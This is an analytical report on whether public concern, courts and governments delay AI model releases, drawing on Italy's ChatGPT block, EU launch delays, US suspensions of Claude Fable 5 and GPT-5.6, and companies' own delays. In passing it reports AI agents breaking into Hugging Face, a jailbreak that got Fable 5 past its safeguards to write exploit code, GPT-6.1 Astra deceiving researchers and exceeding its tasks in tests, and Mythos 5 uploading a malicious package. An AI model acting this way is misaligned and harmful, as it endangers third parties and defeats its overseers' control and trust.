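These campaigns are mostly about bills, water, noise and land. Companies seem to understand this, since Meta spent $6.4 million in the last two months of 2025 on advertisements presenting data centres as a source of jobs. Some opponents also care about AI itself, and in the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a local ban fell when the data centre's AI would have to meet safety standards. But refusing a permit affects tested and untested models equally, so cancelled projects are not evidence that the demand for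 testing works.

People who fear job losses also have a separate demand, and meeting it would take a different law, such as one that limits driverless trucks or improves support for people who lose work.

### Suing without a new law

Courts can act on public worries without waiting for Congress. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

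Foreseeability matters because a defendant in a negligence case is usually responsible only for harms that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The person suing must generally also show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Such a suit does not require a statute about AI. State attorneys general also have broad consumer-protection and public-nuisance powers, and can ask a judge to order a company to change what it does.

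American courts sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Under that formula, reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a six-week delay costs a developer $30 million and would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it could be negligent. A company that expects to pay for such accidents has a reason to wait even if no official has told it to.

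This threat could influence developers more than the fines in SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation, because damages have no such cap. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and it may be hard to prove that a particular safeguard would have prevented an attack. These problems are partly why some legislators want to change the law. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

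The California case is only weak evidence of public influence. The state's attorney general is elected and may gain from suing an unpopular industry, but a break-in at another company would give any attorney general a reason to act. The suit has not kept a product from customers so far. If California wins, developers may want official tests, since a company that has passed one can argue in court that it took reasonable care.

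## When governments held a model back, what happened to its use?

No law has yet kept a frontier model from American customers for failing a safety test, but governments have held AI products back by other means. When an order blocks a product for some people but not others, researchers can compare the two groups much as they would in an experiment. Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT is the closest case to such an experiment. Late launches in the European Union and two American interventions in the summer of 2026 allow rougher comparisons.

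### Italy blocks ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and Italians lost access to ChatGPT. The Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reports that ChatGPT had leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment details on 20 March. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and no filter to keep out children under 13.

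The Garante's president issued the order alone, as an urgent measure, and the full board ratified it on 8 April (Garante, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). The Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its conditions (Garante, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI restored access on 28 April (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands*, 2023), so the block lasted four weeks. Public opinion played no traceable part, and a leak of payment details would give a privacy regulator cause to act regardless of what the public thought of AI.

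In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky used the block to estimate how much ChatGPT helped programmers. They compared the activity of more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They subtracted the change in Austrian and French activity after the block from the change in Italian activity over the same days. The difference measures the effect of the block if activity in the three countries would otherwise have changed in the same way.

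Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days, about half the usual rate of 2.4 percent. The economists found no effect over the next three working days, and none at all among programmers who listed no organisation.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and the halving of output is not among its main results. They studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the block. They found no significant effect on output overall, and their margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4 percent in the chance that a programmer produced something on a given day. But Italians did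 become about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or request).

Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two days they were about 10 percent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's faulty code may have been slowing these programmers down, though ChatGPT may also just have distracted them.

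Four days is a short time to judge a tool that people use on projects lasting months. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. They estimate that losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects, code contributions and proposed changes, by 6.4 percent, and cut programmers' use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. In their data, ChatGPT helped novices' productivity most, which contradicts the earlier result. Slow effects are more likely to appear over a longer window, but other differences between the countries also have more time to distort the figures. The block probably reduced output modestly rather than halving it.

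Neither team could see who was still using ChatGPT, so Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for signs that people were getting around the block. Many used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on Google's 100-point scale, than a model based on other EU countries predicted, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of the hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by nearly 10 percent.

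The extra searches faded within days, which could mean that people had found a way in or that they had given up. Many employers forbid VPNs on their machines, so use probably recovered more at home than at work. Programmers are also a poor guide to how other people fared, because they know more than most about avoiding a block and still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. A student or shopkeeper who used ChatGPT to write letters probably lost more than a programmer did.

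### Late arrivals in the European Union

Italians lost a product they already had, but more often Europeans have had to wait for products that Americans could already use. The dates below come from Markeviciute (2025), *Consumer waiting game*, except those for Siri AI, which come from Apple.

| Product | United States | European Union | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Anthropic's chatbot | 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 10 months |
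| AI Overviews, Google's search summaries | 14 May 2024 | Late March 2025 | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | March–April 2025 | 5 to 6 months |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | Late February 2025 | 2 to 3 months |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Planned for late 2026 | No date as of June 2026 | Unknown |

The table suggests that Italians had fewer legal substitutes for ChatGPT than Kreitmeir and Raschky assumed, and so more reason to look for a VPN. Their study lists Claude and Google's Bard among the chatbots that Italians could still use in April 2023, but Anthropic did not open Claude to the European public until a year later, and TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Bard also reached Europe late.

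Markeviciute writes that American technology products typically reach the EU three to five months late. But her examples are all products that were late or missing, so they cannot show how often this happens. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives a better idea. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Meta had the highest share of late or missing releases in the EU, at about 26 percent.

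The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases, and GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the biggest obstacle, especially the rules on using personal data for training. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. That could change, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study period, and the power to enforce them began even later.

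The laws that did cause delays have little to do with whether a model is dangerous, and a safe assistant could break them. Data protection law governs what companies do with people's information, and the Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from shutting out rivals.

Apple says that EU regulators would make it give rival assistants the same deep access to a phone that Siri AI has, including the ability to read messages and make purchases. It proposed introducing an intermediary over 18 months to limit the danger, but the European Commission refused. If Apple is right about the risk, the law is delaying Siri AI by requiring Apple to be less cautious than it wants to be. But Apple also has a commercial reason to keep rivals out, and it is still bringing Siri AI to European Macs.

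Companies may exaggerate the role of regulation in delaying launches. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in Britain but not in the EU, Davies (2024) reported that experts thought companies could also be using such delays to pressure policymakers. GovAI could not easily detect such a tactic from public sources.

#### Did public opinion cause the delays?

Europeans' wish for privacy may be behind some of these delays, but a demand to test frontier models is not. The EU adopted its data protection regulation in 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT's release. Věra Jourová, the commissioner who led work on it, was content for new products to arrive "one, two months, half a year later" if that made them better for people, according to the think tank CEPA. TechRepublic reports that the consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb also defend the rules.

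Britain kept nearly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, but it had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU enforcing its rules more aggressively and being slow to explain how they apply to language models. The British are more nervous about AI than people in most countries that Ipsos surveyed, so public worry does not seem to have produced longer waits there. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that delays depend more on how regulators act than on how worried the public is.

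#### Has the gap narrowed?

For models, the delay in reaching Europe has almost disappeared. In spring 2025, Meta still released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and its chatbots in WhatsApp and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States. GovAI found fewer delays over time, and none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies had become better at complying, had more to gain from selling widely, and faced clearer rules.

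The gap remains for features built into phones. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* reports that the first Apple Intelligence features arrived only after months of negotiations, and that Siri AI was then delayed too. Europeans who buy a new iPhone may therefore be able to install every leading chatbot as an app, while the phone's own assistant lacks the abilities it has in America.

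#### Did Europeans use AI less?

GovAI counted releases and did not measure use, so its results do not answer this question. News coverage has sometimes suggested that they do. For example, Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, introduces them as evidence that the rules are "stalling AI adoption". The Eurostat figures on business use rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, while Europeans were waiting for several of the products in the table. The delays did not stop this growth, though they may have slowed it.

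The EU had to wait only once for the model that ranked highest at the time. Claude 3 Opus reached Europeans' browsers 71 days late, when Anthropic opened Claude to the EU. Developers could build it into their own software from the first day, so a European firm could already sell a product that ran on it.

Delays probably reduce use most when a company adds AI that users did not ask for to a product. Someone who cannot get Claude will look for another chatbot, but nobody looks for a substitute for search summaries they have never seen. Most American adults read such summaries. Most Europeans could not read Google's for ten months, so their use of this kind of AI must have been lower for about that long. It could then rise quickly, because Google only had to switch the feature on.

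Markeviciute (2025) argues that Americans who get a tool first can build it into their work and discover new uses for it, and that they have months of experience by the time it reaches Europe. Counting users would not reveal this loss to Europe, because Europeans would also be using AI, but less skilfully.

### Washington recalls Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models it had already released to customers. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. On the evening of 12 June it received a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's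 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

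The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the suspension denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the rival models it tested, so others could check the claim.

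Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

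Little in this sequence suggests public pressure. The order came three days after the launch and followed a technical report that the public had not seen. Judging by Verasight's poll on blocking risky systems, most Americans might well have approved of the order. Such support may embolden officials, but it would have existed whether or not Amazon's researchers had found anything. Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but it objected that this order lacked a transparent legal process and that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

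#### What customers did

Nobody has published figures on how people's use of AI changed during the 19 days. All of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so ordinary subscribers could keep using the model they had used the week before. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so probably few people had come to depend on it.

Some businesses had a harder time. Greenberg Traurig warned that software that sent requests to Fable 5 might stop working, including software that switches to the newest model automatically. A firm could redirect those requests to another model, but it might first have to check its promises to customers, its rules on handling data and any regulations for its industry. Firms that had only just moved to Fable 5 could presumably return to their old arrangements. The same order would do far more damage to firms that had relied on a model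 for a year.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 handles the requests that Fable 5 cannot. Even with the suspension over, some programmers therefore do a little less of their work with the frontier model than they would have under the old safeguards. They still use Claude just as much, so the change would not show up in any survey of AI adoption.

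### OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". The preview for partners began on 26 June, and everyone else got the model 13 days later, on 9 July.

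Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that officials worried advanced models could find software flaws that foreign militaries and intelligence services could exploit. OpenAI's own tests gave them some grounds for concern. Its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, though it did not build a complete working attack by itself.

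In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from businesses, developers and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI complied because it thought doing so was the surest way to release the model broadly within weeks.

The two sides disagree about whether the government delayed the release. Axios' *Scoop* cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official is right about the law, since the June executive order made such reviews voluntary. But OpenAI had just watched Commerce shut down its main rival's best model,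 so it had good reason not to treat a request as optional.

The 13 days are probably an upper limit on the delay the government caused. OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in phases because tests cannot anticipate every way people might use it, so it might have held a short preview without being asked. But it told Axios that a staggered release was not its preferred method. The review may also have changed the product. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, and he praised the government's technical ability.

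There is no more evidence here than in the Fable 5 case that public demand for safety played a part. Voters' unease may have made the administration more willing to give up its hands-off approach, but the security concerns seem enough to explain a two-week delay.

Customers without access to the preview could still use GPT-5.5, but some who had tried GPT-5.6 found the older model a poor substitute. Theo Browne, who runs a chatbot company, wrote that he had "quickly started to go insane" after losing access to GPT-5.6. His complaint shows that heavy users can notice the difference between two generations of a model within days, but he is an enthusiast with a product to build, so his reaction is weak evidence about the typical ChatGPT user.

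The two American interventions also overlapped from 26 to 30 June, when most customers could get neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. People who had tested both disagreed about which was better, so many customers would probably have accepted one in place of the other. Instead, they had to use an older model or go to a third developer. Governments can therefore make it harder for customers to switch models by restricting several leading ones at once, even if each restriction is brief.

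### How much adoption could a short delay cost?

Usage data is missing for the American cases, but Pew's figures can be used to estimate an upper limit on how much a delay could have reduced adoption. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose by 16 points in about 18 months, or about 0.9 points a month. If no one else in the country had started using any company's chatbot during a delay, the loss would have been about 0.9 points for each month it lasted.

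| Length of delay | Example | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | GPT-5.6 preview | 0.4 points |
| 19 days | Fable 5 suspension | 0.6 points |
| 6 weeks | Delay that Anthropic chose for one of its own models | 1.2 points |

A loss of 0.6 points would be about 1.5 million adults. Pew's survey of 5,119 people has a sampling error of at least 1.4 points, so it could not reliably detect even the six-week loss. Any apparent effect of these delays in national surveys is almost certainly noise.

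The true loss of users must be much smaller, because growth did not stop. First-time users can try ChatGPT or Gemini for free, and very few of them insist on a model released that week. If one in ten first-time users would have waited for Fable 5, the loss from its suspension falls from 0.6 points to 0.06.

Most of those people would also have started later, when the model came back. If A(t) is the share of people who would be using AI at time t without a delay, and a delay of length d holds everyone back equally, the share at time t becomes A(t − d). The loss is A(t) − A(t − d), or roughly d multiplied by the rate at which A is growing at that time. As growth levels off, the loss shrinks towards zero. A delay can lower adoption permanently only if some people lose interest while they wait.

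The ceiling applies to new users, but a suspension also interrupts existing users. An Italian who used ChatGPT steadily in 2023 and could not get around the block lost four weeks of access, or about 8 percent of a year's use.

Firms that depend on one AI model could lose more. In Commey's model of waiting for a substitute, a firm that takes a month on average to approve a replacement would lose about 14 of the 19 days, while a firm that takes a day on average would lose about one. The firms with the slowest approval procedures tend to be banks and hospitals, which have the most to lose from a hasty change.

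These firms also have to act without knowing how long a suspension will last. On 12 June, Anthropic could only say that it was working to restore access as soon as possible. A bank that began testing a replacement that weekend might have finished just as Fable 5 returned, and paid for work it did not need. If it had waited and the order had lasted until Christmas, it would have lost half a year.

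A cautious firm might respond by keeping a second supplier approved and ready, which costs money but does not reduce its use of AI. It might also wait a few months before using any new model, in case the government objects to it. If many firms did that, an order that lasted 19 days would slow the adoption of frontier models that no government tried to hold back.

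## Why have AI companies delayed their own models?

In 2026, AI developers held back several models without any government telling them to. They gave technical reasons, and none said directly that public opinion caused a delay, so the table grades the evidence for its influence by timing. The evidence is "plausible" if the company decided while public pressure was high enough to have influenced it, and "absent" if even the timing suggests another cause.

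| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main reason given | Evidence that public demand mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos to selected organisations | Skill at exploiting software flaws | Absent |
| After the July break-in | OpenAI pauses some development | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Plausible, but the attack is reason enough |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety standard | Plausible |
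| 30 September | Google limits Gemini 4 Argon to vetted testers | Possible misuse by hackers | Absent |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces three separate delays | Security, alignment and misuse | Plausible |

### Models that are too good at hacking

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. It kept the model from everyone else because Mythos was so good at exploiting such flaws. The break-ins that later alarmed Congress had not yet happened, and the danger did not depend on public opinion about AI. Ordinary customers waited about two months for a comparable model, until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

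Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to prevent misuse by hackers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, found no date for a wider release beyond "soon". Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. The restriction lasted 13 days, as long as OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in the summer.

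The public probably had little to do with the delay. Google also volunteered to give the US government early access, so the launch resembled the sequence in the June executive order, in which officials and trusted partners get access before everyone else.

Google's customers had already waited much longer for other reasons. Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) describes a model that was late before the restriction began, and Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) describes a long gap at the top of Google's range. A company that has fallen behind may have nothing good enough to sell, so those months are not evidence of caution. Safety was also not the only limit on access afterwards. Oberoi's *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (2026) reports that Google brought the model to the Gemini app for subscribers to two paid plans, a limit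 that presumably had more to do with revenue than with preventing hacking.

### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. The model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

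OpenAI was under heavy pressure by then. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had paused some development work afterwards. Senators were negotiating a safety bill, and Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's president signed the White House accord the day after the company confirmed the cancellation.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra makes commercial sense even without public demand, though such demand could also have mattered. OpenAI expected the model to improve on GPT-6 Astra especially at working without human help. A customer who leaves an agent alone with company files needs it to follow instructions and report honestly on what it did, so a deceptive agent is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

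The explanation for the cancellation depends heavily on when OpenAI set its standard. If the standard was in place before July and the model failed it, that failure could explain the cancellation without the break-in or the public reaction. If OpenAI raised the standard afterwards, the break-in probably contributed to the decision, and public alarm may have too. OpenAI did become stricter at some point. In November, a spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

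The earlier pause is even easier to explain, because any company whose software attacks another has to find out how it happened and may end up in court, as OpenAI did in California. The pause cannot have stopped everything, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

### Three delays in one essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out a plan for AI legislation and describes what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had made three separate delays, which affect customers very differently. One concerns pretraining, the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

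| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason given | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and protect the model from theft | A future model may arrive later |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | The filters were below the standard that stronger models need | Some launches have already slipped |
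| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model and strengthened its controls | To improve monitoring and control | No direct effect |

Many news reports merged Anthropic's release pause with its training delay. Johnson reported a six-week pause in the release of the company's latest model, but six weeks was the length of the training delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also wrote of a paused release while describing a delay in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the release pause, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, led with the training delay.

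Anthropic plans to start pretraining the model in January and will still have to refine and test it after that. Anthropic tied the release pause to the quality of its filters and gave no end date, so the pause might end before January or long after it.

The training delay may also be longer than six weeks. If Anthropic had meant to start before 20 November, waiting until 1 January will delay training by more than six weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

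Even so, the delay may slow AI progress very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold, so the company can presumably make up most of the lost time with better methods.

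Lifland expects more from an experiment by Anthropic, which will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of future models. If the company kept to this while AI took over more and more of its research, Lifland's median forecast is that the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. His forecasts are very uncertain, but they illustrate that the announced length of a delay may be a poor guide to its effect.

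Some readers doubted that the training delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would need its computers for the later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Neither offered evidence, and outsiders cannot check without seeing Anthropic's original schedule.

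### The pressure on Anthropic

Anthropic announced its training delay in a difficult month. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it unsafe. Nolan reports that on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. The CEO's essay came less than four weeks after the midterm elections. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) points to the coming change in the balance of power in Washington and to growing calls for restrictions.

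Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones, and several researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

These critics are a small and unusual part of the public. The protesters wanted a ban on a particular research practice, whereas most poll respondents want testing before release. Employees have seen what the unreleased models do, so they would worry even if voters were indifferent. They also have far more influence than a typical voter, because they can resign, talk to reporters or join a competitor.

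Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is fairly close to admitting that outside opinion affects safety decisions, but Amodei was describing the industry in general and did not give outside opinion as a reason for the November delays.

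Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects it can mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, whether or not those practices were the deciding factor for them. Other companies could then overestimate how much recruits care about safety. He also thinks circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious, which would make its stated reasons unreliable.

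Amodei denied that any safety or security incident, or a credible concern about one, caused the pretraining delay. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, the denial covers only that delay, so incidents may have contributed to the other two. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, mentions that Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. That kind of failure can happen before any customer has the model, so tighter limits on internal use are a natural response.

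Apart from any public pressure, Anthropic also had a reason to protect its models from theft. Nolan reports rumours from the weekend before the essay that the company had found new ways to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A thief who obtained such a model could presumably use it to look for the same weaknesses, which would be a good reason to improve security before training a stronger model.

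So much happened in November that the timing fits almost any explanation. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post found the timing suspicious because the six weeks would end around when the new Congress took office. The essay's date is also a poor guide to when the decision was made, since an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay in Mills's article six days earlier.

Politics probably affected the announcement. Amodei presented the voluntary measures as evidence that Anthropic believed in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. He still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", a position close to that of the poll respondents who preferred safety standards to a ban. But a company can delay a model for technical reasons and announce the delay when it is politically useful.

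### How incidents could turn public concern into delay

Public opinion could influence a company even if nobody there discussed a poll. An incident makes people more worried about AI, which makes the next incident more damaging to the company that causes it. Customers may leave, legislators may pass stricter laws, and juries may be less forgiving. A company that expects these consequences has a reason to set a stricter standard for its next model.

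Delaying a model makes financial sense for a company if the delay costs less than the losses the company can expect it to prevent. Courts use a similar test for negligence, but they also count harm to others. Suppose six weeks of extra safety work would cost $40 million in lost sales and reduce the chance of a serious incident by 2 percentage points. If an incident would cost the company $1.5 billion in damages and repairs, the work saves an expected $30 million, so the company releases the model on time. Now suppose a summer of break-ins alarms the public so much that another incident would cost a further $1 billion in lost contracts and new restrictions. The expected saving rises to $50 million, so the company delays the model. Its executives can truthfully say they did so to prevent an incident, although they would have released the model on time without the public alarm.

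But engineers also learn from break-ins that their models are more dangerous than they had thought. Suppose the public does not react and an incident would still cost $1.5 billion, but the engineers now think that six weeks of work would reduce the chance of one by 3 percentage points. The expected saving is $45 million, so the company again waits. An outsider would see an incident followed by a delay in both cases, although public concern influenced the decision only in the first.

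Both effects could have contributed to the decisions of September and November. OpenAI kept growing despite the ChatGPT boycott, which suggests that lost customers are probably the smaller part of the harm public anger does to a developer. Lawsuits, new laws and the loss of valued employees are more serious threats. A developer may therefore care about public opinion mainly because of what courts, legislators and its own staff might do.

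Internal documents could show whether public pressure or test results did more to delay a model. Good evidence of public influence would be a risk assessment that estimated the cost of hostile legislation, a message from the company's lobbyists asking it to hold a launch until after the election, or a stricter standard that followed a public outcry without any new test results. Minutes that discussed only test results would suggest that public pressure mattered less.

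Researchers could also compare how a company responded to two equally serious incidents, one that became public and one that it kept secret. If the company tightened its rules much more after the public one, that would suggest its executives cared about outside reaction and not only the danger, provided that the company had learned as much from the secret one.

Some of this evidence may eventually become public. California's lawyers can ask for OpenAI's internal records in their suit over the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic must now tell its shareholders about important risks. However, lawyers write such warnings to cover almost everything, and a general reference to public hostility would reveal little about any one model.

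### What customers had in the meantime

Customers had several new models to choose from during these delays. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. Customers could use any of these after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Those who had expected an upgrade in October waited less than two months longer, and may have got a better model than the cancelled one.

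Google was releasing models even faster. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four in the seven weeks to 18 November, when Google launched Gemini 4 Neon. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in the firm's rankings in late October while only selected users had access to it. For a time, most customers could use only lower-ranked models, though some were nearly as good.

Anthropic's customers have lost little so far. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay does not affect the models already on sale. Artificial Analysis ranked one of those, Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of Neon. The release pause affects customers sooner, because some would have had a newer Claude model by now. They can keep using the current one or switch to GPT-6.2 Astra.

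Because people had so many alternatives, the companies' delays probably had no measurable effect on how many people used AI. They mostly changed which version people used, and for how long. The delays would most affect firms that needed an ability only the delayed model had, such as handling longer agent tasks without supervision. Such a firm might postpone its project or assign an employee to supervise an older model.

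Adoption of frontier models could slow much more if companies stopped releasing their best ones altogether. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use and selling products built on them for business, science and mathematics. A drug company could then buy a list of promising molecules without access to the model that found them. AI use could keep rising while the models available to customers fell further behind the frontier.

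## Does competition cancel the effect of public caution?

A company that holds back a model gives its customers a reason to try a competitor's. If enough of them leave, the company has less money for computing power, its engineers move to whoever has the best models, and legislators pay more attention to the new leader. Executives expect this, so they express concern about safety but still release on schedule. Governments have a similar problem, because a country that slows its own developers may fall behind rivals that do not. If this argument is right, public caution does not delay the release of models, though it does change what companies and governments say.

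Every executive in the industry could prefer to wait and still release a model because each expects the others to release theirs, so the argument does not depend on anyone being reckless.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e ("enmity") measures how much the team minds losing to a rival.

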